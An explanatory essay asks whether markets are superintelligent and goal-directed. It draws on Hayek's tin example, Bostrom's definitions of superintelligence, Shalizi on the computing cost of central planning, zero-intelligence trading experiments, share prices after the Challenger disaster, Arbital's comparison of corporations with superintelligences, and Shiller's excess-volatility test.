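# Are markets superintelligent, and do they have goals?

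## What a market does, and what "superintelligent" and "goal" mean

In a market, people and firms exchange goods, services or assets at prices that no single participant sets for the whole market. Markets coordinate production across continents and condense what millions of people know into prices. No person could do either, so some writers on artificial intelligence describe markets as superintelligences that already exist. Others answer that a market is too limited to deserve the word, or that it does not want anything. The disagreement bears on the broader question of whether a system that thinks far better than people must also have goals.

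How capable a market is and whether it has goals are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The answers also depend a lot on how we define words that people use loosely, including "market".

### How a price carries information

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) asked how a society can make good use of knowledge that nobody possesses as a whole. He was thinking less of science than of local facts. For example, a shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and a dealer notices that a commodity costs less in one place than in another. A central board cannot simply collect such facts, because they go out of date quickly and are lost in statistics. Statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Leaving each decision to the person on the spot solves only part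 of the problem, since that person does not know what is happening elsewhere.

Prices supply what is missing, and Hayek's example was tin. If a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of tin disappears, buyers compete for a supply that no longer meets demand, and the price rises. A can maker on another continent sees the higher price and uses less tin. He doesn't need to know which of the two events happened, and Hayek thought it very significant that the cause makes no difference. A few people do know the cause, and they move supplies towards the new need. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources. The effect then spreads to tin's substitutes, to the substitutes for those substitutes, and to everything that contains any of them.

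Hayek was impressed by how little each participant has to know. He compared a producer who follows prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. The price gives the can maker both information and a motive to act on it, because ignoring it costs him money, so nobody has to order him to.

A price change passes on existing knowledge and also creates new knowledge, because it pushes people to try something new. According to Conversable Economist's *Hayek on Decentralized Information in Markets* (2025), the users of tin do not know how much they could save until circumstances force them to experiment. A planner who sent every factory a questionnaire would get guesses back, even if every factory answered honestly.

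Economists can judge the resulting allocation of goods by whether it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Hayek opened his essay by stating that the best use of known resources requires the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods to be the same in all their uses. That rate is the most of one good that a user would give up for a little more of the other. Suppose a bronze foundry would give up as much as three kilograms of copper for one more kilogram of tin, while a solder works would give up a kilogram of tin for anything above one kilogram of copper. Swapping two kilograms of copper for one of tin would leave both better off, so the original allocation was not Pareto-optimal.

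Common prices close such gaps without anybody looking for them. If tin costs twice as much as copper, the foundry gains by buying tin and giving up copper until its own rate has fallen to two, and the solder works gains by doing the reverse until its rate has risen to two. In symbols,

MRS(foundry) = price of tin ÷ price of copper = MRS(solder works).

Neither firm has to know that the other exists. However, an allocation can be Pareto-optimal even if one person owns nearly everything, so the standard does not measure fairness.

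For Hayek, the existence of one price for a commodity brings about the solution that a single mind with all the information might just conceivably have reached. His explanation doesn't require such a mind, though readers understandably go on to call the market one. Participants see only their own surroundings, and information spreads because their fields of vision overlap. Hayek says the adjustments are "probably never 'perfect'" and get worse as prices grow more rigid, and he claims only that the tin users "move in the right direction". His tin example is a thought experiment without figures, so it explains how a market can solve this type of problem but not how well real markets do. A price also leaves out useful information. A can maker deciding whether to buy new machinery would want to know if the shortage will last a month or ten years, but he can't learn that from today's tin price.

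### A market, a firm and an economy

The can maker is a firm, an organisation whose managers direct its people and equipment. The tin market is the set of people and firms that buy and sell tin. An economy includes all the markets, firms, households and public bodies in a society. Arguments about the intelligence of "the market" often switch from one of these to another.

Confusing firms with markets matters most when the question is about goals. A firm's board can adopt a target and dismiss a manager who misses it, but nobody has that role for the tin market as a whole. Evidence that companies pursue profit therefore doesn't show, without further argument, that the market in which they meet pursues anything. Hayek, who later denied that the market has ends of its own, drew the distinction in terms of planning. He held that all economic activity involves planning, but that under central planning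 one authority draws up a single plan for the whole system, while under competition many separate people each make their own.

When people confuse the market with the wider economy in discussing capability, they usually credit the market with what the economy achieved. A new vaccine comes out of an economy that contains universities, hospitals, courts and tax-funded laboratories, and only some of the work behind it is exchanged at market prices. It is also hard to credit a firm alone, because firms depend on the market. Hayek observed that even a large and highly mechanised plant keeps going because it can draw on the market around it for roof tiles and stationery. When the can maker's engineer works out how to coat steel with less tin, the thinking happens inside the firm, but the market supplies the price that made it worth paying for, so anyone who calls the market intelligent has to decide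 how much of the engineer's intelligence to count.

### What counts as superintelligent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adopts this definition and adds the term "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold.

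An older definition sets a stricter comparison and explicitly excludes organisations. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creativity in science. Such an intellect could run on any material, including an ensemble of networked computers, and need not be conscious. Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community do not qualify because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Organisations might overcome the objection about performance by getting better at more things, but that would not make them intellects.

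The third chapter of the 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", and the book compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, organised so that their joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

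The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching together would be only a little quicker than one. Collectives do best when a task splits into parts that people can work on at the same time, and they improve when they gain members or organise them better. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, says corporations are closest to the collective form. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but it cannot write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity either,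 though this is a guess.

Bostrom measures collective superintelligence, the form a market seems to fit, against the cognitive systems of the early twenty-first century, including present-day collectives. If today's markets count as cognitive systems, they are part of that baseline, and a market would have to vastly outperform itself to be a collective superintelligence in his sense. He allows that humanity's collective intelligence today might look close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene, before farming and writing. His general definition compares a system with human beings instead, so a present-day market could qualify. People who disagree about whether the market is a superintelligence may be comparing it with different things.

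There is still no settled standard of comparison for superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) informally describes artificial superintelligence as a system "more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans", and includes large collectives of AI agents among the routes to it. A market can easily allocate the world's tin better than one person could. Outperforming a large organisation of experts is harder, and this is the comparison Hayek had in mind when he contrasted competition with a central board. Even that would not make a market superintelligent in the general sense, which requires a system to far exceed human cognitive performance across nearly all domains, of which allocating tin is only one.

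### Four senses of "goal"

People mean different things when they say that something has a goal. In the weakest sense, a goal is a state that a system tends towards. A marble released on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but a lump of clay in its path may stop it, because the marble has no means of finding a way round. Economic equilibrium is a goal in this sense at most. A market is in equilibrium when buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell at the going prices, so nobody has a reason to change course. Hayek thought the concept useful only as a preliminary, because it describes where adjustment would end but not how people with partial knowledge get there.

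A thermostat, unlike the marble, keeps a quantity near a set value. If it is set to 20 degrees and someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. It corrects for draughts, cold nights and open doors without anyone having listed them in advance. But its responses are fixed. If an electrician connected it to a cooler by mistake, it would keep the cooler running while the room got colder.

In the third sense, a system has a goal when its choices fit a ranking. Suppose a cat prefers fish to chicken, chicken to biscuits, and fish to biscuits. An observer can assign 3 to fish, 2 to chicken and 1 to biscuits. This is a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the system always chooses the available outcome with the highest number. Only the order matters, so 300, 2 and 1 would work equally well. If the cat instead chose biscuits over fish but kept its other two preferences,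 its choices would form a circle and no numbers would fit them. The function summarises what the cat does and doesn't have to correspond to anything in the cat's head. Fitting a ranking can be very easy, since even a falling stone fits one in which lower is always better, if its movements count as choices.

In the strongest sense, a goal is an end that the system represents and plans for. A traveller who has to be in another city by noon looks up the trains, sets an alarm and packs the night before. When she hears that the train drivers are on strike, she books a coach instead. She has in mind an outcome that has not happened yet, compares ways of bringing it about, and drops a plan that will no longer work.

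Her change of plan shows what "goal-directed" means. A system is goal-directed when it selects its behaviour because of the outcome the behaviour leads to, and would change its behaviour if something else led to that outcome. The traveller meets this test, but the marble and the miswired thermostat do not. The cat's ranking doesn't settle whether the cat is goal-directed, because a cat could choose consistently from habit or because it expects a particular meal. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of agency for such cases, but the informal test is enough to distinguish goals from capability. *Superintelligence 5* makes the same distinction when it mentions "goal directed vs. reflexive" as one of the ways minds might differ besides intelligence.

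The table sorts examples by the two properties. "Highly capable" here means only better than people at some demanding mental task, because there is no familiar example of full superintelligence that everyone accepts. Markets are not in the table yet. The tin example gives some reason to put them in the upper row, at least for problems of allocation, but no reason to prefer either column.

| | Goal-directed | Not goal-directed |
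|---|---|---|
| **Highly capable** | A chess program, which selects a move for the positions it leads to | A pocket calculator, which turns the same keystrokes into the same answer whatever follows from it |
| **Not highly capable** | A mouse that looks for another way to the food when someone blocks its hole | A marble in a bowl |

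## The view that markets are already superhuman intelligences

The post *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, states this view outright. It measures intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services, and defines "superintelligent" as more intelligent than something else, in this case people who are not organised at all. Humanity would produce much less without markets, so on these definitions markets are superintelligent. The post uses this claim in an argument about the dangers of AI.

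Many things meet definitions this loose. Villagers who pass buckets along a line put out a fire faster than the same villagers running separately to the well, and total output would also fall without roads, but neither a bucket line nor a road network comes close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A stronger argument needs a task that requires a lot of knowledge or calculation and that markets perform but no single person or planning office could.

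### A pencil that nobody knows how to make

Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958) traces the origins of an ordinary pencil. The cedar grows in northern California, and a mill in San Leandro cuts it into slats. The graphite comes from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, and the makers mix it with clay from Mississippi. The eraser contains rape-seed oil from the Dutch East Indies and pumice from Italy. Producing each ingredient also takes tools that other people made. Somebody had to mine ore for the loggers' saws and grow hemp for their rope, and thousands of people had a hand in the coffee the loggers drink.

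Read concluded that no single person on earth knows how to make a pencil, although American factories turned out about one and a half billion a year. The president of the pencil company and a graphite miner each contribute a tiny part of the know-how, and their contributions differ only in type. Read found no "master mind" directing the process, and some of the people involved have never seen a pencil.

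He expected readers to find it extreme to count a coffee picker in Brazil, but said he would stand by it. His claim depends on going that far back, because a carpenter who could buy cedar, graphite and glue could make a usable pencil at home. She couldn't make one starting from a forest and an ore deposit, let alone make pencils cheaply enough that schoolchildren can easily replace the ones they lose.

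A defender of the view can also use Read's essay to answer the objection that markets are good at only one thing. Read thought the pencil was one of the easier cases, and also mentioned cars, calculating machines and airliners. Nearly every project needs materials and skills from strangers, so markets help with medicine and music as well as pencils.

Read wrote the essay to argue that governments should leave creative work alone, and it was published by the Foundation for Economic Education, which he founded. But his list of contributors includes lighthouse keepers, who commonly work for a public service, so the pencil isn't a product of markets alone. His example shows that people can make a pencil without anyone understanding the whole process, but not that a planner would have failed.

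### How large the planner's problem is

A planner could reply that no single person has to know everything. An office with thousands of staff might collect the know-how and let computers work out what each mine and mill should do. Cosma Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how much computing this would take. It discusses *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet economists who hoped to plan an economy mathematically.

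Their method was linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped pioneer. A mill, for example, can use its cotton and machine time to make towels or nappies. The planner gives each product a weight, say three points for a towel and one for a nappy, and looks for the quantities that score the most points without using more cotton or machine time than the mill has. "Linear" means that the ten-thousandth towel takes exactly as much cotton and machine time as the first. With two products, you can easily find the answer on graph paper. A national plan has a variable for every product and a constraint for every limit on resources or production.

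Let n be the number of variables, m the number of constraints and ε the error that the planner will accept. For the fastest algorithms Shalizi knew of, the guaranteed number of arithmetical steps is proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, m + n is a fixed multiple of n, so the first two factors together grow like n^1.5 × n², or n^3.5. Doubling the number of variables then makes the calculation about 11 times as long, and having 1,000 times as many variables makes it about 30 billion times as long.

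Shalizi took his Soviet figures from the economist Alec Nove, who wrote that the USSR had 12 million identifiably different products in 1983, down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoe. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, which he considered very conservative, there are 12 billion variables, and a single plan takes 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years, to compute.

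He looked for ways to make planning feasible and found none that worked. Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because computing time depends on the error only through its logarithm, so going from an error of 0.01 percent to 1 percent only halves the time. Planners might calculate only the right prices and leave the rest to firms, but as far as anyone knew, finding those prices is as hard as finding the plan. Nor can planners save time by dividing the economy into small, independent problems, if only because all production needs labour and labour is scarce.

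Planners could treat the planning problem as if it split into independent parts, and give each part to a separate computer that solves it without including its effects on the others. Shalizi pointed out that each computer would then be very much like a firm, and the mismatches between them very much like what critics of capitalism call the anarchy of the market. Some of the worst mismatches disappear if the computers also adjust to each other through prices and quantities. In Shalizi's argument, splitting a central plan into pieces small enough to solve therefore leads to something like a market economy.

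This is the best support the view has, but the thousand years comes from an upper limit on the work that particular algorithms need. A faster algorithm could shorten the time enormously. If computing time grew with the square of n, the same thousandfold increase in n would turn one second into a million seconds, or less than twelve days.

Markets also don't solve the same problem as the planner. Shalizi cited a result by Rob Axtell that people trading in pairs can come within ε of a set of equilibrium prices in a time proportional to n² × log(1/ε), much faster than any central method then known. But the equilibrium they reach depends on the path the trading took, and it lacks other properties of the one a central computer would look for, so part of the market's speed comes from solving a less demanding problem. Fixed costs, such as the crew and fuel that a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk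 needs however few people are on board, take the planner's problem out of the class that those algorithms can handle. They also undermine the theorems that markets reach the best outcome.

Markets do have one advantage that doesn't depend on the speed of computers, which is that nobody has to decide how much every product matters. A planner has to give each product in each place a weight before calculating anything, and Shalizi doubted that any person or committee could do so sensibly. In a market, each buyer decides only whether a particular coat is worth its price to her, and producers learn from what sells. The resulting weights favour buyers with more money.

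Even so, much of the planning in a market economy takes place inside organisations. Shalizi quoted the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who imagined a Martian looking at the Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The Martian would see large green areas joined by red lines, because most people work inside organisations. Anyone who credits "the market" with making the pencil is therefore also crediting it with a lot of work that was planned inside firms.

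### What different writers conclude from the comparison

Comparisons between markets and AI now appear in the business press. Bloomberg Law's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by describing a system that takes in billions of data points, seems all-knowing and lacks common sense, then identifies it as the US stock market. Writers who make the comparison draw very different conclusions, and most stop well short of calling markets superintelligent.

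Richard Danzig's *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) classes markets with computers as artificial intelligences. In his account, people invented machines, bureaucracies and markets because a single mind can handle only so much data. Each system reduces reality to narrow inputs (bits for machines, form entries for bureaucracies, prices for markets) and finds patterns in them without understanding the context. Danzig says they process information "at speeds, in quantities, and with accuracies that surpass human capabilities". This claim covers only one type of work, so it would make a market superhuman in the way a pocket calculator is, not a general superintelligence.

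Danzig defines intelligence loosely, as a cluster of features that includes an opaque ability to take in information and produce decisions or information of higher value. He admits that what counts as intelligent depends on who is judging, and says people should choose a definition for its usefulness. He includes opacity because people tend to dismiss a system they fully understand as "just computation", and he adds that if markets were predictable we wouldn't need them.

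This makes intelligence depend partly on the observer's ignorance. If an economist explained every movement in the price of tin, the tin market would allocate tin as well as before and yet seem less intelligent. The problem matters little for Danzig's project, which is to learn about machines from long experience with markets and bureaucracies. For example, he recommends putting machines that keep changing on probation and auditing them repeatedly, as an office does with junior staff. That could be good advice even if markets aren't intelligent.

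Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell use the same resemblance to argue that AI models are not emerging minds. Their article in *The Economist*, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023), starts from an internet meme about the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H.P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. People share the meme to suggest that there is something alien behind a friendly chatbot. Farrell and Shalizi reply that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are similar to markets and bureaucracies, which are much older.

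Farrell's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) argues that markets, bureaucracies and language models all condense more human knowledge than anyone could grasp, but that none of them is intelligent or can make choices on its own behalf. All three can look monstrous to someone who has just lost a job or got stuck in an official procedure. Farrell quotes Spufford's remark that many people can't resist describing markets as "giant reasoning machines", and thinks they make the same mistake as people who call language models intelligent.

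*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives the clearest reasons for this denial. It argues that a price is a "lossy" summary, meaning that it leaves out information nobody can recover from the price alone. Such summaries are useful only because people perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise those models on new evidence, and think up new goals. Markets organise and transmit what people have worked out, and would have nothing to transmit if people lacked these abilities.

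In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They also use the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago to show how simplification in a market can go wrong. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could then mix good grain with poorer grain until the mixture barely qualified for a better grade, and the farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed.

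Farrell and Shalizi accept that markets greatly increase what people can do together. They use the economist Brad DeLong's phrase "anthology intelligence" for what human beings become when markets, bureaucracies and democracies let them coordinate their use of accumulated knowledge. On this description, humanity is intelligent and the market is one of its tools.

There is little disagreement here with the LessWrong post about what markets achieve. The dispute is over whether good results are enough to make something intelligent, or whether it must also be able to perceive the world and revise its own beliefs. Comparing markets with language models can't settle this, because a reader who already thinks language models are intelligent could accept every similarity Farrell lists and conclude that markets are intelligent too.

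In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, the computer scientist Michael Jordan (2025) criticizes AI developers for taking the cognition of an individual human as their baseline, although much of human intelligence is social and cultural in origin. He thinks it is as reasonable to compare a language model to a culture as to a person, because a user is indirectly dealing with the huge number of people who wrote its training text. He suggests that a market is a better metaphor for emerging AI systems than a chatbot or a personal secretary. He is proposing a way to design such systems, and he doesn't claim that markets are superintelligent.

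One of Jordan's examples shows how market rules can draw out information that more data would not. A buyer has to decide which products to bring to market, and the suppliers know better than she does which ones are good. Testing more samples reduces her errors but gives the suppliers no reason to be honest. So she offers them a menu of contracts, which may require a supplier to pay part of the testing costs, and sets the terms so that nobody can expect to profit from a bad product. Suppliers then reveal some of what they know through the contracts they choose.

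### Traders who bid at random

If rules can do that much, a market should still get good results when its people are replaced with something far less intelligent. Economists can test this with a double auction, in which buyers make bids, sellers make offers, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. In a laboratory version, each buyer has a private value for a token and each seller has a private cost. The experimenters know these values and costs, so they can calculate the largest total gain that trading could produce. Allocative efficiency is the share of that gain that the traders achieve.

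Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers. The programs didn't remember earlier trades, learn from them or try to make a profit. They then imposed a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from paying more than their values and sellers from accepting less than their costs. This was enough to raise efficiency close to 100 percent. After comparing these programs with random traders without the constraint, Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and does not depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

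A small example shows how random bids can produce a good allocation. Suppose three buyers value a token at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers have costs of $3, $5 and $9. Each buyer wants one token and each seller has one. The largest possible gain arises when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers:

(10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10 dollars.

The $10 buyer might trade with the $9 seller and waste her one purchase on a gain of only $1. Suppose each buyer bids a random amount between zero and her value, and each seller asks for a random amount between his cost and $12, with every amount in the range equally likely. When the $10 buyer meets the $3 seller, her bid is at least as high as his ask about 27 percent of the time. When she meets the $9 seller, her bid is high enough less than 2 percent of the time, because she has to bid more than $9 and he has to ask for no more than her bid.

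Without the constraint, a buyer might pay $11 for a token worth $4 to her, and a seller might accept $2 for a token that cost him $9. If trading continued until all three tokens had changed hands, the total gain would be (10 + 8 + 4) − (3 + 5 + 9) = $5, half of what was available.

This result gives some support to the view that a market has an intelligence of its own. The usual objection is that a market's intelligence comes from its clever participants, and here the participants were not clever. But the result also makes "intelligence" look like the wrong word, because a process can sort things reliably without working anything out, as a sieve does when it sorts gravel by size.

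The rules of the auction may not fully explain its efficiency either. An auctioneer doesn't normally know what a token is worth to each buyer and can't stop her from overpaying. In an ordinary market buyers have to refuse bad bargains themselves, so the budget constraint gives the random traders a little of the good sense that real people have. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, attributed the high efficiency of double auctions, even with untrained human traders, to the observable rules that define a market, provided that individuals stay within them.

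But these markets were small and simple. The traders exchanged a single good whose values and costs the experimenters had fixed, so they didn't need to judge quality, guess next year's demand or invent anything. Read's pencil depends on people having found out how to make lacquer and keep graphite from crumbling, which they couldn't have learned from random bidding. The experiments support the claim that simple rules can allocate existing goods well, which is only part of what the pencil example requires.

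The result is also hard to extend to a whole economy. Gode and Sunder could report an efficiency close to 100 percent because they could calculate the best possible outcome and compare the auction with it. Nobody can make that comparison with 12 billion variables. So economists can measure a market's performance accurately only on problems they can already solve without it, and have to judge its superhuman performance on large problems by less direct evidence.

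### Share prices after the Challenger disaster

Some of that evidence comes from the stock market, where traders face questions that nobody can yet answer. The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the Dow Jones news wire reported the crash eight minutes later. Journalists writing for the next day's newspapers did not know the cause. After more than four months of work, a presidential commission blamed the seals in the booster rockets, which lost their resilience at low temperatures. Morton Thiokol had made the boosters.

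Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, examined how soon share prices had pointed to that firm. Their event study compared each share's return on the day of the event with its normal behaviour over the previous three months. The table gives their figures for the four main shuttle contractors.

| Firm | Part in the shuttle programme | Return on the day | Distance from average return, in standard deviations | Share of sales to NASA |
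|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −11.86% | 6.49 | 18.23% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −3.25% | 1.89 | 10.95% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −2.48% | 1.42 | 11.86% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −2.14% | 1.63 | 8.53% |

Investors traded about 1.74 million Morton Thiokol shares that day, compared with a normal 100,000. A delay to the shuttle could have hurt Morton Thiokol the most because NASA accounted for a larger share of its sales. Maloney and Mulherin calculated that this would explain a fall of about 4.5 percent, which leaves most of the 12 percent fall unexplained. In a comment on the blog post *Crowds and market caps* (2005), James Surowiecki, who had discussed the case in a book, accepted that the firm's greater dependence on the shuttle may explain part of the gap, but added that it was a small conglomerate that also made airbags,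 salt and chemicals.

The size of the fall also roughly matched the company's later losses. Morton Thiokol lost about $200 million in market value that day. Maloney and Mulherin calculated that the disaster later cost it $207 million: $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, about $40 million in profit given up on repair work, and about $150 million in profit on a contract it stopped bidding for. The two largest figures are based on an assumed profit rate of 10 percent.

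How quickly the market identified the firm is less clear. Maloney and Mulherin suggest that it took minutes, because a flood of sell orders led the New York Stock Exchange to halt trading in Morton Thiokol at 11:52 while the other three shares continued to trade. Their price data suggest it took longer. When Morton Thiokol next traded, at 12:36, it was 6 percent below its price before the crash, but Martin Marietta was down 8 percent. The prices clearly diverged only later in the day, as the other three shares recovered and Morton Thiokol kept falling. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, a separate study of NASA contractors, found that within days the market had singled out Morton Thiokol as the firm most likely to be affected, though not necessarily as the firm at fault.

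A single case can't show much about share prices in general. A random guess among four firms would be right a quarter of the time, and people are more likely to remember a disaster if the market picked the right firm afterward.

The market also may not have discovered anything that nobody knew. NASA had raised concerns about the seals as early as 1982, Morton Thiokol had asked a meeting of outside experts for help three months before the launch, and on the morning of the launch its engineers recommended postponing it because of the cold. People who knew this may have sold shares, or others may have drawn conclusions from the trading halt. Maloney and Mulherin found no large trading profits and could not determine how informed traders had moved the price. If informed traders were responsible, the market passed on knowledge that a few people already had, as in Hayek's tin example.

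That would still be impressive, but it makes the comparison with the commission misleading. Investors only had to judge which firm was likely to lose the most money, and they could act on a suspicion. The commission had to find out how the rocket had failed and support its answer with evidence, which nobody could have learned from a share price.

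## The view that markets fall short of superintelligence

Share prices implicated Morton Thiokol, but investigators had to explain why the rocket failed. Writers who think markets fall short of superintelligence expect gaps like this, because some kinds of thinking hardly improve when more people join in. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, makes this case in detail. It discusses companies, so each of its points needs checking before being applied to markets.

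### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Arbital's main distinction is between tasks that many people can work on at once and tasks that they can't. A company easily outperforms any individual on the first kind. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because one group can work on the wings while another works on the landing gear, and they only have to agree on how the parts fit together.

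Go, by contrast, can't be divided into separate jobs, because each move has to fit the plan behind the earlier ones. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010, when the best players were still human. The company could let its strongest player play, but thousands of colleagues wouldn't improve her moves much, and she would lose to the world champion.

A group can still collect suggestions and keep the best one, but the gains from adding more suggestions shrink quickly. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of 10 independent ideas will score about 131 on average. Adding 90 more ideas raises that to about 150, and adding another 900 raises it only to about 165.

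Even this overstates what the group can do, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. A committee of experts would probably have rejected that move.

Arbital also cites a real chess game that Garry Kasparov, whom many considered the world's best player, played over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. The game began on 21 June 1999, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move. Four young chess stars then had 12 hours to recommend replies, and the public had 18 hours to discuss them and vote. The World Team played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

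Kasparov's win fits Arbital's argument, but the game was close. One of the World Team's advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a tree of possible continuations and added other people's suggestions and refutations to it. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Later computer analysis proved that the position at move 50 was a draw with best play, and the World Team made its losing mistake on move 54. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, and he admitted afterwards that he had been reading his opponents' discussions.

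Three years earlier Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters, so the World Team's organisation probably made a big difference. It brought a crowd close to the level of the best individual, but not beyond it. However, the World Team played only one game, and it had help from grandmasters and chess programs. A vote also gives a beginner as much influence as a grandmaster, whereas a market lets confident people stake more.

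### Four tests for a firm and a market

Arbital then checks companies against a list of properties an advanced AI might have. Four of these are especially useful for comparing companies with markets.

The first is epistemic efficiency, which means making estimates that an observer can't predictably improve on. Such estimates can be wrong, as long as nobody can tell in advance whether they are too high or too low. Companies usually fail this test. If a company promises a product by March and its engineers all know it won't be ready before summer, anyone who talks to the engineers can make a better forecast than the official one. Arbital says the very few companies that run well-funded internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on such questions, may be exceptions. It suggests these markets are rare because they embarrass overconfident managers.

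Arbital treats large companies as inefficient but their share prices as efficient, because if investors knew that a price would rise next week, they would buy today, and their buying would raise it today. Its only evidence for this contrast is that a share price often plunges after a company does something stupid.

There is no contradiction in this. Suppose a company will be worth $80 a share if its board agrees to a bad merger and $100 if it doesn't. If investors think there is a one in four chance of the merger, the shares trade at

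0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95 dollars.

Suppose a company's board approves a merger that is a mistake, and the share price falls. The prices before and after the approval may both have been reasonable estimates when investors set them. A share price reflects investors' estimate of what a company is worth under its current managers, including the blunders they are likely to make, but it doesn't determine the company's strategy. A shareholder who knows a better strategy still has to persuade the board or gather enough votes to replace it.

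Instrumental efficiency applies the same idea to strategy. A system has it if an observer can't predictably find a better strategy for the system's goals. Companies fail this test too, since people can often see a better way to achieve a company's goals. Arbital adds that there is no known way to combine many people's strategic judgement as a prediction market combines their forecasts. The test is hard to apply to a financial market because people disagree about whether markets have goals. If we assume, for example, that a market's goal is to direct savings to the most productive investments, it would fail whenever an economist could name a rule, such as stricter disclosure of company accounts, that would make it do this better.

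A company can get more done in a week by hiring more people, but it can't make a single decision faster than the people involved can think. Financial markets are quicker. Shares in the shuttle contractors reacted within an hour of the Challenger explosion, and computer programs now trade faster than any person can respond. However, only prices move this fast. If the price of tin doubles this afternoon, opening a new mine will still take years.

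The last test is self-improvement. An AI might be able to rewrite its own algorithms, but a company can't redesign its employees' brains, and Arbital says that cruder attempts at self-improvement tend to end in bureaucracy. A LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, replies that organisations include their computers as well as their staff, and can buy more computing power or pay for AI research. That reply has become stronger as companies hand more of their work to AI. Markets improve when traders who forecast badly lose money and so have less influence on prices. But this only shifts influence among existing traders. It doesn't change the rules of trading, which exchanges and governments set.

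A company therefore does badly on all four tests, while a financial market does well on the first and partly on the third. The claim that markets are superhuman thinkers depends heavily on epistemic efficiency, so it matters how efficient their prices are.

### Whether share prices move too much

The economist Robert Shiller published the best-known challenge in 1981, in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* He started from the theory that a share is worth all the dividends it will ever pay, with later dividends counting for less. Once the dividends are known, we can calculate what the share was really worth at an earlier date. Call this value p*. If the market price p was the best possible forecast of it, then

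p* = p + forecast error,

and the error must be unrelated to the price. Otherwise, investors could have used the price itself to improve the forecast. It follows that

variance of p* = variance of p + variance of the error.

Prices should vary less than the values they forecast, because the variance of the forecast error can't be negative. Similarly, a sensible temperature forecast for a day three months ahead stays close to the seasonal average, while the actual temperature may be far above or below it.

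Shiller compared American share prices since 1871 with the dividends that followed and found that prices had moved five to thirteen times as much as news about future dividends could explain. Even in the Depression, dividends fell well below their long-run growth path for only a few years, too short a time to justify such large swings in share prices.

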